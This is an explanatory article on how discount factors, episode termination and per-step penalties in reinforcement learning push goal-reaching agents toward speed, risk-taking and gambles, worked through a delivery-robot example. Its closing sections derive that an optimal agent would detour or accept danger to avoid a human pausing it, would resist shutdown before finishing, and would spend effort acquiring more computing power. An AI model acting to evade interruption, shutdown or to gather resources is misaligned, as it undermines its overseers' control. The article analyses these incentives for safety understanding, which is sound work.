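# How discounting and episode termination turn goal-reaching rewards into pressure for speed

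## Goal-reaching tasks, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers often use it for tasks with a definite finish, such as leaving a maze, putting a ring on a peg or carrying a parcel to an office. For these tasks, it seems natural to reward the program only for finishing. Whether the program's aim is then as modest as it seems depends mainly on whether a late reward counts for less than an early one and on what happens after the program reaches the goal.

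### Agents, rewards and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out the standard vocabulary. The *agent* is the learner and decision maker, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and observes a new state. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. For a robot in a building, that might be its position and battery charge. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy.

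An *episode* is one attempt at the task, such as one trip through the maze, and each episode starts afresh. The *time to goal*, T, is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, or infinity if it never does. T may differ between episodes under the same policy because chance can play a part. A policy's *success probability* is the chance that an agent following it ever reaches the goal, or reaches it by a stated deadline.

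The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest average return. Before adding up the rewards, most algorithms multiply each one by a *discount factor*, γ, from 0 to 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and at γ = 1 rewards are not discounted. The textbook chapter does not discount the next reward, so a reward k steps ahead has weight γ^(k−1). Using γ^k instead multiplies all returns by the same constant, which does not change how policies compare.

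Discounting keeps the total reward finite in a task without an end, where it could otherwise be infinite. With a discount factor γ below one, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ). Common learning algorithms also converge faster with a smaller discount factor, as Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) point out in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. Some discounting is habit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) observes that practitioners commonly keep γ below one to favour short-term rewards, even in tasks of fixed length, where γ = 1 would work. A finite sum and faster convergence have nothing to do with how urgent the goal is, but the same γ still determines how much reward the agent loses by reaching it late.

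### How an episode ends

An episode can end through termination or a time limit. *Termination* happens when the task itself is over, for example because the robot has arrived or broken, and no more reward can be earned. A *time limit* is a fixed number of steps after which the software ends the episode, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software library for training environments, defines termination as depending on the state the agent has reached, while a cut-off, called truncation, depends only on elapsed time. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two.

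The distinction matters because learning algorithms use estimates of future return. After termination, that return is zero. The usual way to represent this is an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) gets the same return without the extra state by setting the discount factor to zero on the episode's last transition. If the episode is cut off instead, the agent could have collected more reward, so the algorithm should include an estimate of the return from the final state onward.

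Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a race over a set number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the best policy may cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because nothing after the finish affects its reward. If the finish counts as a cut-off, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it earns somewhat less reward within the race but drives the last stretch more safely.

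A time limit can also be a real part of the task, for example when only the score within a fixed period matters. Pardo and colleagues argue that the state should then include the number of steps remaining, because the best action in a given position can be different with three steps left than with three hundred. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied practice, they argue for treating it as an interruption and counting the value of what would have followed. Confusing the two cases changes what the agent learns, because ending an episode can raise or lower the return, depending on the rewards it cuts off.

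### Three ways to reward arrival

A *sparse goal reward* is given only once, when the agent reaches the goal. If the reward is 1 and the agent arrives at time T, the return is γ^T. If the agent never arrives, the return is 0. Without discounting, the return is 1 for every finite T, so slow and fast successes score the same. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which studies hard-to-find goals such as a key in a keyhole, uses this undiscounted form and ends the episode at the goal, so the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal within the time allowed.

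That indifference can be a problem. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise that asks why a maze robot shows no improvement with training when it earns +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Koenig (1997) in effect answers this in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, explaining that an agent that reaches the goal always collects a total reward of one, so the learning algorithm cannot distinguish a short path from a long one. A designer who wants shortest paths from this kind of reward therefore needs discounting.

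A *per-step penalty* instead gives the agent −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, where the episode terminates. Speed is the explicit aim, and the reward encourages it even without discounting, because the undiscounted return over T steps is −T. With discounting, and with each penalty applied at the start of its step, the return is −(1−γ^T)/(1−γ), which also gets worse as T grows. In golf, for example, each stroke counts as −1, and the value of the ball's position is minus the number of strokes still needed. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem of this form a *minimum-time task*.

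In their setup, the −1 per step keeps accumulating after an agent runs out of time. The software moves the agent to a different starting position, adds a penalty for the reset, and continues the same episode with the same goal. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then arrives in 25 steps has a return of −385.

The remaining form gives a reward of +1 for every step the agent spends at the goal. Vasan and colleagues call it a contact reward and describe it for a simulated robot arm whose fingertip should reach a target quickly and stay there. Each episode runs for a fixed 1,000 steps, regardless of when the fingertip arrives, so an arm that arrives sooner and stays collects more reward. If the episode never ends, discounting also favors arriving sooner, because staying at the goal forever is worth 1/(1−γ) at the moment of arrival, and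 each step of delay discounts that value by another factor of γ.

*Speed pressure* is the gain in return from reaching the goal one step sooner. Without discounting, it is 0 under a sparse goal reward and 1 under a per-step penalty. It is also 1 under a contact reward in a fixed-length episode, provided the agent can stay at the goal after arriving. A discount factor below 1 makes speed pressure positive under the sparse goal reward too, no matter how early the agent already arrives.

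Designers do not always choose among these forms with speed in mind. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) treats a reward on arrival and a constant penalty until arrival as the two typical ways of modelling a planning problem, and adopts the penalty. Often the concern is how quickly the agent learns, rather than how quickly it reaches the goal. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, examined this for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Koenig's thesis explains that if all estimates start at zero and only reaching the goal is rewarded, no estimate changes until the first arrival, and the agent wanders at random for a time that can grow exponentially with the number of states. A penalty of −1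 per action changes an estimate after the first action, which steers the agent away from what it has already tried. When actions have predictable results, the worst-case time to the first arrival then grows only as the cube of the number of states.

So there is a good reason to penalize each step that has nothing to do with speed. It isn't decisive, because Koenig also shows that the search is tractable with a discounted reward at the goal if the value estimates start at one instead of zero.

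Sowerby and colleagues compared a reward on arrival with a per-step penalty on a chain of 60 states, with the goal at the far end and γ at 0.95. The smallest difference in value between the right action and the wrong one was about 0.0024 with the arrival reward and 0.0485 with the per-step penalty. Both figures match the speed pressure at the end of the chain furthest from the goal, where a wrong move wastes a single step. The pressure there is about twenty times larger under the penalty, although raising the arrival reward from 1 to 20 would close the gap. The larger difference is easier to learn from, and the agent learned faster with it. A designer who chooses the penalty for faster learning also gets a stronger preference for speed.

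### Goals of limited ambition

Some AI safety researchers would like advanced systems to have goals that they can finish. The wiki entry *task goal* defines a "task" as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, because one more paperclip is always an improvement. A goal that the agent either reaches or does not reach seems much better. *AI Alignment*, a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the example of a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The robot scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, which seems harmless at first.

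Even without time pressure, an agent with such a goal can keep trying to raise its probability of success. The entry *soft optimizer* describes an agent whose goal is that at least one car be pink. The agent prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. If it can always improve its chances slightly by using slightly more resources, its preferences give it no reason to stop.

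Timing is a separate source of pressure, and it remains even when success is certain. If the reward for filling the cauldron is discounted, filling it at step 9 scores higher than filling it at step 10. The score never exceeds 1, but that doesn't limit how much effort is worth making to get closer to 1. In many tasks this does no harm, since an owner who sends a robot on an errand probably wants it back soon. It becomes a problem when saving a step uses up something that the reward leaves out, or puts the errand itself at risk.

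Several proposals try to make agents maximize less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists "satisficers", which take the first action whose value passes a threshold, and training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) replaces maximization with a target range for the expected total. A discount factor below one also makes the distant future count for little, but it shrinks the value of future rewards gradually, whereas a horizon cuts them off. When a goal is within reach, each step of delay therefore reduces the discounted reward for reaching it.

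### The delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a parcel to an office and can take one of two routes. The corridor takes 20 steps and is always safe. The shortcut takes 10 steps but passes a stairwell, where the robot has a 5% chance of falling at step 5. A fallen robot cannot recover, so the foot of the stairs is a *trap*, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the office, and all other rewards are 0. A reward of 1 at step T is worth γ^T.

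The stairs example has a precedent in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000), which studies planning around traps such as steep slopes for outdoor robots and staircases for indoor ones. Koenig and Liu note that in these situations reaching the goal is often the primary objective and travel time is secondary. The owner of a delivery robot probably has the same priorities.

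Pardo and colleagues built a more complex problem of the same kind, in which a vehicle is behind a slow queue of cars, nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. The delivery robot example is simpler because it involves a single choice between a safe route and a quick one.

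If the only reward comes on arrival, a fallen robot receives nothing further, so the return is the same whether the episode ends at the fall or continues. With a per-step penalty, the return would depend on whether the fall ends the episode or leaves the robot at the foot of the stairs, losing 1 at every step.

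## Proofs that the fastest route is optimal

If the building had no stairwell, every route would get the parcel to the office, and the routes would differ only in length. A reward R on arrival at step T gives a return of γ^T·R. Each extra step multiplies this return by γ, which is below one, so the shortest route has the highest return. This holds for any positive R and any discount factor between zero and one, so a robot with γ = 0.5 and a robot with γ = 0.9999 rank the routes in the same order.

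*Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2021) states a lemma that any optimal policy takes a shortest path in a task with one rewarding state, where arrival ends the episode. The researchers wanted this result to speed up learning. If the best policy never goes back and forth, a training algorithm can penalize doing so without ruling that policy out.

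*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) shows how the same preference builds up in value iteration, a standard algorithm. The algorithm starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly recalculates each value from those of the neighbouring states. After one sweep, only the states next to the goal have a positive value, equal to the goal reward B. After two sweeps, the states two moves away have the value γB, and eventually a state d moves away has the value γ^(d−1)·B. An agent that always moves to the neighbour with the highest value therefore gets one move closer each time. In the paper's example, a four-by-four maze whose start is eight moves from the goal, it takes eight sweeps before the agent has values to follow from the start.

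Under a sparse goal reward, the value of a state encodes how many steps remain to the goal. If a reward at step T counts as γ^T and γ is 0.99, a value of 0.818 means 20 steps remain. Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) use this property in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*.

### Routes of uncertain length

When the arrival time T is random, the expected return depends on the average of γ^T, not on γ raised to the average T. Suppose one route always takes 20 steps and another is equally likely to take 10 or 30. Both average 20 steps, but at γ = 0.99 the first has an expected return of 0.818 and the second 0.822, because arriving ten steps early adds 0.086 to the return and arriving ten steps late subtracts only 0.078. For this reason, Koenig and Liu describe a discounting agent as optimistic in the face of uncertainty.

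Sohn and colleagues deal with this by defining the length of a policy's path as the fixed number of steps that would give the same return, which is log_γ of the average of γ^T. By that measure, the unpredictable route is 19.5 steps long. So when arrival times are random, an optimal policy is "fastest" only in this sense, and it may take more steps on average than an alternative whose arrival times vary less.

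A bigger restriction is that the proof of the lemma averages γ^T only over runs that reach the goal, which is harmless if all the policies are equally likely to get there. For tasks with several rewarding states, Sohn and colleagues add an assumption to this effect, that some optimal policy matches a shortest-path policy in its probability of reaching each rewarding state first. The stairwell example violates that assumption. Successful runs always take 10 steps by the shortcut and 20 by the other route, but 5% of shortcut runs never reach the goal.

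The return for a goal reward of 1 is the success probability p multiplied by the average of γ^T over successful runs. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) derives limits from this for agents with goals such as reaching a target without a collision. If episodes last at most H steps, the return lies between γ^H·p and p. With H = 20, the lower limit is 0.818p at γ = 0.99 and 0.998p at γ = 0.9999. A policy with the highest discounted return therefore succeeds at least γ^H times as often as the most reliable policy available, a guarantee that is strong only when γ^H is close to one.

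### Adding a cost for each step

Suppose the agent pays a cost c at the start of every step until it reaches the goal, and then receives R. The costs form a geometric series, so the return is

−c·(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + γ^T·R

and collecting the terms that contain γ^T gives

−c/(1 − γ) + γ^T·(R + c/(1 − γ)).

A penalty of c per step until arrival is equivalent to a penalty of c at every step forever, plus a reward on arrival that cancels the remaining penalties. The discounted total of the perpetual penalty is c/(1−γ), which is the same for every policy. The canceling reward is also worth c/(1−γ) at the moment of arrival, so it acts as an addition to the goal reward. An agent that never arrives doesn't receive it, and the formula still holds because γ^T is then zero.

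If arrival times vary, the same argument holds with the average of γ^T in place of γ^T. Adding a step cost to a discounted goal reward therefore doesn't change how policies rank, even when their success probabilities differ. It only increases the differences in value between them, because it has the same effect as raising the goal reward by c/(1 − γ). With R = 1, c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this increase is 1, so speed pressure doubles. With c = 1 and γ = 0.95, it is 20, which explains the twentyfold gap that Sowerby and colleagues measured between a per-step penalty and a goal reward.

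The scale of the speed pressure matters when the reward has other parts. If the delivery robot is also penalized for the energy it uses, doubling the speed pressure doubles how much energy is worth using to save a step.

These proofs require that the episode end only when the robot reaches the goal. If a fall also ended the episode, a robot that fell would avoid all further step penalties without delivering the parcel.

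At γ = 1 the formula breaks down because it divides by 1−γ, but the undiscounted return is just R − cT. If every policy eventually reaches the goal, the best one has the lowest expected arrival time. A policy that might never arrive has infinite expected cost, which is why Koenig and Liu can prove that undiscounted step costs lead to arrival with certainty wherever that is possible.

According to *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009), researchers have studied this minimum-time problem since at least 1962, under names including the pursuit problem, the first passage problem and the stochastic shortest path problem. Values in this problem can also be interpreted in terms of distance. *DISCOVER* (2025), which describes a method for choosing practice goals on the way to a distant one, treats the value as minus the expected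 number of steps and relies on the triangle inequality, by which a trip through an intermediate goal is never shorter than the best direct trip.

At γ = 1, the comparison again depends on the ordinary average number of steps, so the route that takes 10 or 30 steps ties with the one that always takes 20.

### Discounting as a clock that may stop

A discount factor can also be interpreted as the probability that the episode continues at each step. If the episode has a 1% chance of ending at every step, after which the agent can earn nothing, the probability that it is still running after T steps is 0.99^T. An undiscounted reward of 1 at step T therefore has an expected value of 0.99^T, the same as its discounted value at γ = 0.99.

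Chatterjee and colleagues prove this for agents that must reach a target before they fail, such as an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision. If a random clock has a probability of 1−γ of stopping at each step, the discounted return equals the probability that the agent reaches the target before it fails and before the clock stops.

A delivery robot with γ = 0.99 thus behaves as if its only objective were to deliver the parcel before the world ends, which happens after about 100 steps on average. If it takes the 20-step corridor, the world ends before it arrives about 18% of the time. The robot can't delay the end or check how much time is left, so it can reduce this risk only by arriving sooner.

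Some real tasks do have such a clock. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), which credits the identity to a 1994 textbook by Martin Puterman, gives the example of commercial projects, which a change in regulation or consumer taste can end. But a constant γ makes the clock equally likely to stop at any step of either route, so it is a poor model when the risk depends on the agent's state or actions. The stairwell, for example, is dangerous at only one step of one route.

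*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) bases the discount factor γ on how long a process is likely to last. It rejects the usual explanation, that discounting keeps an infinite sum finite, because this doesn't explain what γ means. For an industrial process with one decision per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, the matching γ is about 0.999998. A γ of 0.99 would describe a process that lasts four days on average. A designer who picks 0.99 because training converges faster therefore gives the agent a deadline that the real process doesn't have, and an optimal agent will hurry to meet it.

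The clock also makes late events unimportant. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces separate survival requirements for every future step with a single requirement that the agent survive until the clock stops. This is much easier to handle but weaker. At γ = 0.99, a system that is certain to run for 500 steps and then break immediately meets a 99% survival requirement, because the clock has nearly always stopped by then.

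### How much one step is worth

If an agent would otherwise arrive at step T, arriving one step sooner adds γ^(T−1)·(1−γ)·R to the return. The table lists this speed pressure for R = 1 and the percentage by which each saved step raises the return.

| Discount factor | Step 19 instead of 20 | Step 199 instead of 200 | Increase in return per step saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0135 | less than 0.000000001 | 11.1% |
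| 0.99 | 0.0083 | 0.0014 | 1.01% |
| 0.999 | 0.00098 | 0.00082 | 0.10% |
| 0.9999 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.01% |

The percentage gain from saving a step depends only on γ, because each saved step divides the return by γ. The absolute gain also depends on the distance to the goal. Heavier discounting usually increases it for a nearby goal, but at γ = 0.9 a goal 200 steps away is worth so little that saving a step adds almost nothing. For a route of T steps, the absolute gain is largest at γ = 1 − 1/T, which is 0.95 for 20 steps and 0.995 for 200.

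At a fixed γ, the gain from saving one step also grows as the agent gets faster. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal at step 19 instead of step 20 adds 0.0083 to the return, and reaching it at step 1 instead of step 2 adds 0.0099.

The pressure for speed is limited in size because the total return can never exceed R. On the 20-step corridor, saving time can add at most 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18, to the return, so an optimal robot would never accept a larger penalty to arrive sooner. But an earlier arrival always scores higher, however early the robot already is. If the robot only had to arrive by step 20, it would gain nothing by arriving at step 19.

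The cap limits only how much *reward* the agent will give up for speed. If the reward leaves out battery wear, an optimal policy will accept any amount of wear for a gain of 0.0001. Moving γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 then makes the pressure for speed about eighty times smaller but doesn't change the optimal policy. It may still change what a real agent learns, since small differences in value are harder to learn from.

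Under an undiscounted step cost, the pressure does not weaken for late arrivals, and the return has no lower limit.

### Discount factors very close to one

When policies differ in both speed and reliability, their ranking depends on γ. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens as γ approaches one. The paper is motivated by language models that write out their reasoning and then give an answer, which a checker marks right or wrong. But the theory applies to any task in which the agent ends the episode itself within H steps and then receives 1 for success or 0 for failure.

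Let p be the success probability, L the average length of the successful runs, and ε = 1−γ. For small ε,

return ≈ p·(1 − ε·(L − 1)).

The derivation keeps the first two terms of the expansion of (1−ε)^(T−1), which are 1 and −(T−1)·ε, and averages over the successful runs. The exponent is T−1 because Ayoub and colleagues don't discount a reward on the first step. The error is at most ½·(H−1)·(H−2)·ε².

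In this formula, success counts in full and length counts only in proportion to ε, so as ε shrinks, any difference in success probability eventually outweighs every difference in length. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to one. Ayoub and colleagues' main theorem is that such a policy has the highest achievable success probability and, among the policies that share it, the shortest successful runs on average.

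The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another policy succeeded more often than the Blackwell-optimal one. As γ approaches one, its advantage in success probability p stays the same while the terms involving length shrink to zero. For γ close enough to one, the other policy would therefore have the higher return, which contradicts Blackwell optimality. Now suppose another policy succeeded equally often but had shorter successful runs. The success terms cancel, and the largest remaining difference is the one in length. This difference is proportional to ε and the error is proportional to ε², so for small enough ε the faster policy has the higher return, which is again a contradiction.

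For the delivery robot at γ = 0.999, the formula gives about 0.98 for the corridor and 0.94 for the shortcut, with an error of at most 0.0002. The corridor is Blackwell-optimal, although a low enough discount factor reverses the ranking. If a second safe corridor took 18 steps, the robot would use that one.

Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three policies. The first two always succeed, in either three or four steps, but the second needs the fourth step more often. The third finishes in two steps but sometimes fails. Suppose the first needs the fourth step 20% of the time, the second needs it 80% of the time, and the third succeeds 90% of the time. At γ = 0.99, their returns are 0.978, 0.972 and 0.891. The first policy is the best at every γ above about 0.915, and the third is the best below that.

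A threshold like this always exists when the number of policies is finite. The difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots. Once γ passes the largest of these roots below one, the ranking of the policies stays the same as γ approaches one. The highest threshold in a finite collection of problems works for all of them.

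Ayoub and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound on where the threshold lies, but it is far too cautious to use. For a problem with ten states (counting the same position at two different times as two states), a fixed start and probabilities in multiples of 1/20, the bound covers only discount factors within about 10^−673 of one. Actual thresholds can be much further from one, as the 0.915 shows, and in practice Ayoub and colleagues look for a suitable discount factor by trial and error.

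The converse of the theorem is false. A policy can have the highest success probability and the shortest average run without being Blackwell-optimal, because the terms in ε² can break the remaining tie. For example, the route that takes 10 or 30 steps beats the one that always takes 20 at every γ between 0 and 1.

A small penalty per step closely matches discounting for policies that always succeed, but not for policies that sometimes fail. Ayoub and colleagues describe the two as equivalent in this setting, which therefore needs qualifying. A wrong answer also ends the episode here, so an undiscounted step penalty grows with the length of failed runs too, which gives the agent a reason to give up quickly on problems it can't solve. Under a discounted goal reward, the length of a failed run makes no difference, because discounting a reward of 0 still gives 0.

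At γ = 1, speed no longer affects the return under a sparse goal reward, so the first two policies in the example both score 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal here, but slower policies are now optimal too. Each policy's return changes smoothly as γ rises to one, but the set of optimal policies changes abruptly. If a robot can choose only between safe corridors of 18 and 20 steps, then at γ = 0.9999999 only the 18-step corridor is optimal. At γ = 1 with no step cost, either corridor is optimal, and so is circling the building first, as long as the parcel still arrives.

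## What an optimal agent gives up to save time

When routes differ in reliability as well as length, discounting determines how much reliability an optimal agent gives up for a shorter route. At γ = 0.99, the delivery robot's safe 20-step corridor has an expected return of 0.99^20, or 0.818. The 10-step shortcut has an expected return of 0.95 × 0.99^10, or 0.859, so the optimal robot takes it even though it falls down the stairs on one trip in twenty. This conclusion comes from the return formula, not from an experiment.

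The robot's choice changes at the discount factor where the two returns are equal. Setting γ^20 equal to 0.95·γ^10 and dividing by γ^10 gives γ^10 = 0.95, so the threshold is about 0.9949. At γ = 0.995 the robot narrowly prefers the corridor. A designer who tried 0.99 and 0.995 to see which trained better could end up with one robot that takes the stairs and another that takes the corridor.

By the same algebra, an agent that could arrive safely at step T will accept a failure risk of up to 1 − γ^k to arrive k steps sooner. This limit doesn't depend on T, so it is the same for short and long routes. The table lists the largest acceptable risks, which are also derived.

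| Discount factor | To save 10 steps | To save 100 steps | To save 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

When the time savings are small, an optimal agent will accept up to about 1−γ in added failure probability for each step it saves. With γ = 0.99, that is one percentage point per step, which is a large risk if failure means a robot falls down the stairs.

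### Why discounting favours gambles

Koenig and Liu trace this behaviour to the convexity of γ^T, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out as the arrival time T grows. A route that is equally likely to take 10 or 30 steps therefore beats one that always takes 20.

Suppose one plan always takes 10 steps and another takes either 1 or 19 with equal probability, so both average 10. At γ = 0.99, the sure plan is worth 0.904 and the gamble 0.908. At γ = 0.9, the values are 0.349 and 0.518, a much larger difference.

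Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which measures how much someone values each outcome. Someone with a convex utility function prefers a lottery to receiving its average for certain. Koenig proves that a discounted goal reward amounts to a convex utility function. An agent that reaches the goal in T steps earns a discounted reward of γ^(T−1). If it instead receives −1 per step without discounting, its total reward r is −T, and the exponential utility function (1/γ)^r turns that total into γ^T. The discounted reward and the utility differ only by the constant factor γ, so they rank all plans identically, including plans that may never reach the goal.

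Koenig considers this a more useful way to understand discounting than the two standard interpretations. In one, the agent can earn interest on its rewards, but robots usually can't invest theirs. In the other, the agent has a fixed chance of dying after each action, which few robots need to plan for.

Gambling on time is sometimes sensible, though rarely when delivering parcels. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, describe a competition won by the fastest robot to find a coffee pot. If the designer's robot is no faster than its rivals and second place is worth no more than last, it should take chances.

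Even without traps, a strong enough discount changes the plan completely. Koenig's example is a robot that has to build a stack of three blocks, coloured black, white and black. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving one takes a minute, but the robot drops the block nine times out of ten when stacking it on another. The plan with the lowest average time paints two blocks and always takes six minutes. Another plan only moves blocks, and averages 21 minutes but takes three if every move succeeds. Koenig's results imply that painting is optimal when the discount factor per minute is above about 0.39, and that the 21-minute plan is optimal when it is below about 0.01. As the discount factor approaches zero, the agent ranks plans only by their best case.

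Those discount factors are far below the ones designers normally use. When the agent can get trapped and never reach the goal, milder discounting is enough to change the plan, because the convex discount curve flattens out towards zero and so limits how bad it is never to arrive. At γ = 0.99, arriving at step 500 is worth 0.007 and never arriving is worth 0, so a very late parcel is worth barely more to the agent than a lost one. In another of Koenig's examples, one plan reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise never does, while a second plan always takes three steps. If utility halves with each step, the first plan scores 0.25 and the second 0.125.

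### When a penalty per step guarantees arrival

With an undiscounted penalty per step, an optimal agent is certain to reach the goal whenever some policy can guarantee it. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The interaction of representations and planning objectives for decision-theoretic planning tasks*, show that discounting removes this guarantee, whether the agent is penalized for each step or rewarded on arrival.

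Suppose the delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 per step until it delivers the parcel, and a fallen robot keeps receiving that penalty forever. Without discounting, the total penalty is 20 for the corridor, while the expected total for the shortcut is infinite. At γ = 0.99, a penalty that continues forever adds up to only 100. The total is then 18.2 for the corridor and 14.1 for the shortcut, so the robot again prefers the shortcut. Discounting makes the total penalty for losing the robot finite, at 1/(1−γ) times the penalty for one step.

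A designer can instead keep the discount and remove the traps, which Koenig and Liu call the selective state-deletion method. In Koenig's thesis, the planner first deletes every state from which no plan is certain to reach the goal, along with every action that could lead to such a state, and then solves what remains as usual. For the delivery robot, this deletes the foot of the stairs and the action that passes the stairwell, leaving the corridor.

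The method works because discounting alone doesn't make an agent give up on its goal. Koenig proves that if every state has a plan that is certain to reach the goal, and every action has a cost, then an agent following a plan with the highest convex exponential utility always reaches the goal. If a plan could lead the agent into states from which it would never reach the goal, changing a single action in at least one of those states would give it a chance of getting there. That chance has positive utility, while never reaching the goal has a utility of zero, so the original plan was not optimal. The argument doesn't apply to the stairwell example, because no action gets a fallen robot back up the stairs.

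Deleting states works only if the planner knows where the traps are, and a learning agent often discovers a trap only by falling into it. The method also needs at least one perfectly safe route. If the corridor carried even a one-in-a-million risk of a permanent breakdown, the planner would have to delete the starting position too. Where the method applies, the agent still gambles on time, preferring a safe plan that takes 1 or 19 steps to one that always takes 10.

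An undiscounted penalty has a similar problem when no route is perfectly safe. Every policy then has an infinite expected total penalty, so the total doesn't distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld propose two ways to handle this in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*.

A planner can assign failure either a finite or an infinite penalty. A finite penalty suits someone with a ticket to a concert in another city that evening, who can hire an expensive jet or risk a cheap flight with a tight connection. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the cheap flight is reasonable. An infinite penalty suits climbers planning an ascent of Everest. The planner then maximizes the probability of success first, and minimizes expected cost only among the plans that share the highest probability. If the finite penalty is high enough, both methods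 choose the same plan.

If an explicit penalty D for failure applies only when the agent enters a trap, a state with a small chance of success can be worse than the trap itself, because the agent accumulates penalties for its attempts and then usually incurs D as well. Raising D does not fix this. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent accept D and stop in any state where continuing would bring an expected penalty of at least D.

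Roche, Watanabe and Chanel object that neither strict priority nor a failure penalty lets a human operator directly set the balance between safety and efficiency. Strict priority leaves nothing to adjust, and a failure penalty affects the balance only indirectly. A discount factor is even less direct, since a designer may choose it without considering safety.

### Avoiding interruptions

Suppose a person can pause the delivery robot for d steps, perhaps to let people through a doorway, and discounting continues during the pause. The robot would have arrived at step T and now arrives at step T + d, so it loses

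γ^T − γ^(T+d) = γ^T·(1 − γ^d).

With T = 20, d = 10 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.078. If the robot can avoid the pause by taking a detour of a steps, it arrives at step T + a rather than T + d. The detour is better whenever a is less than d, for every discount factor between zero and one. At γ = 0.9999, the pause lowers the return by only 0.001, but an optimal robot still takes a nine-step detour to avoid a ten-step pause.

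The robot has less reason to avoid a pause that may not happen. If the person pauses it half the time, avoiding the pause is worth a detour of four steps at γ = 0.99, but not five. The robot would also accept some danger to avoid a pause. According to the table of acceptable risks, at γ = 0.99 it would accept up to a 9.6% risk of falling down the stairs to avoid a ten-step pause that is sure to happen.

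These derivations all assume an agent that knows about the pause and how to avoid it. Researchers have also used small simulated grids to test how learning agents respond to interruptions.

At γ = 1, with no deadline and no penalty per step, the pause doesn't reduce the robot's return, so the robot has no reason to avoid it, but also no reason to cooperate. An undiscounted penalty of 1 per step restores the incentive to avoid the pause, since a ten-step pause then lowers the return by 10. A deadline can also restore it, because the robot loses the entire reward if the pause makes it miss the deadline.

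A robot that is 20 steps from the office loses all of its future reward if someone switches it off permanently instead of pausing it. The loss is 0.818 at γ = 0.99 and 1 at γ = 1, so removing the discount slightly strengthens the incentive to avoid a shutdown before delivery, even though it removes the incentive to avoid delays. After delivery, the robot has no more reward to lose, so it has no reason to resist a pause or a shutdown.

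### Acquiring resources

An agent can also save time by becoming faster. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, but the agent can double its speed by first spending 100 steps getting more computing power or a second robot. The task then takes 500 steps, for a total of 600. The proof for routes that are certain to succeed shows that an optimal agent prefers 600 steps to 1,000 at every discount factor between zero and one.

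In general, doubling an agent's speed is worthwhile if doing so takes less than half the time the task would otherwise need. For a 20-step task, the agent would spend at most nine steps on doubling its speed. A more distant goal therefore justifies spending more time on getting faster, even though the goal is no more ambitious.

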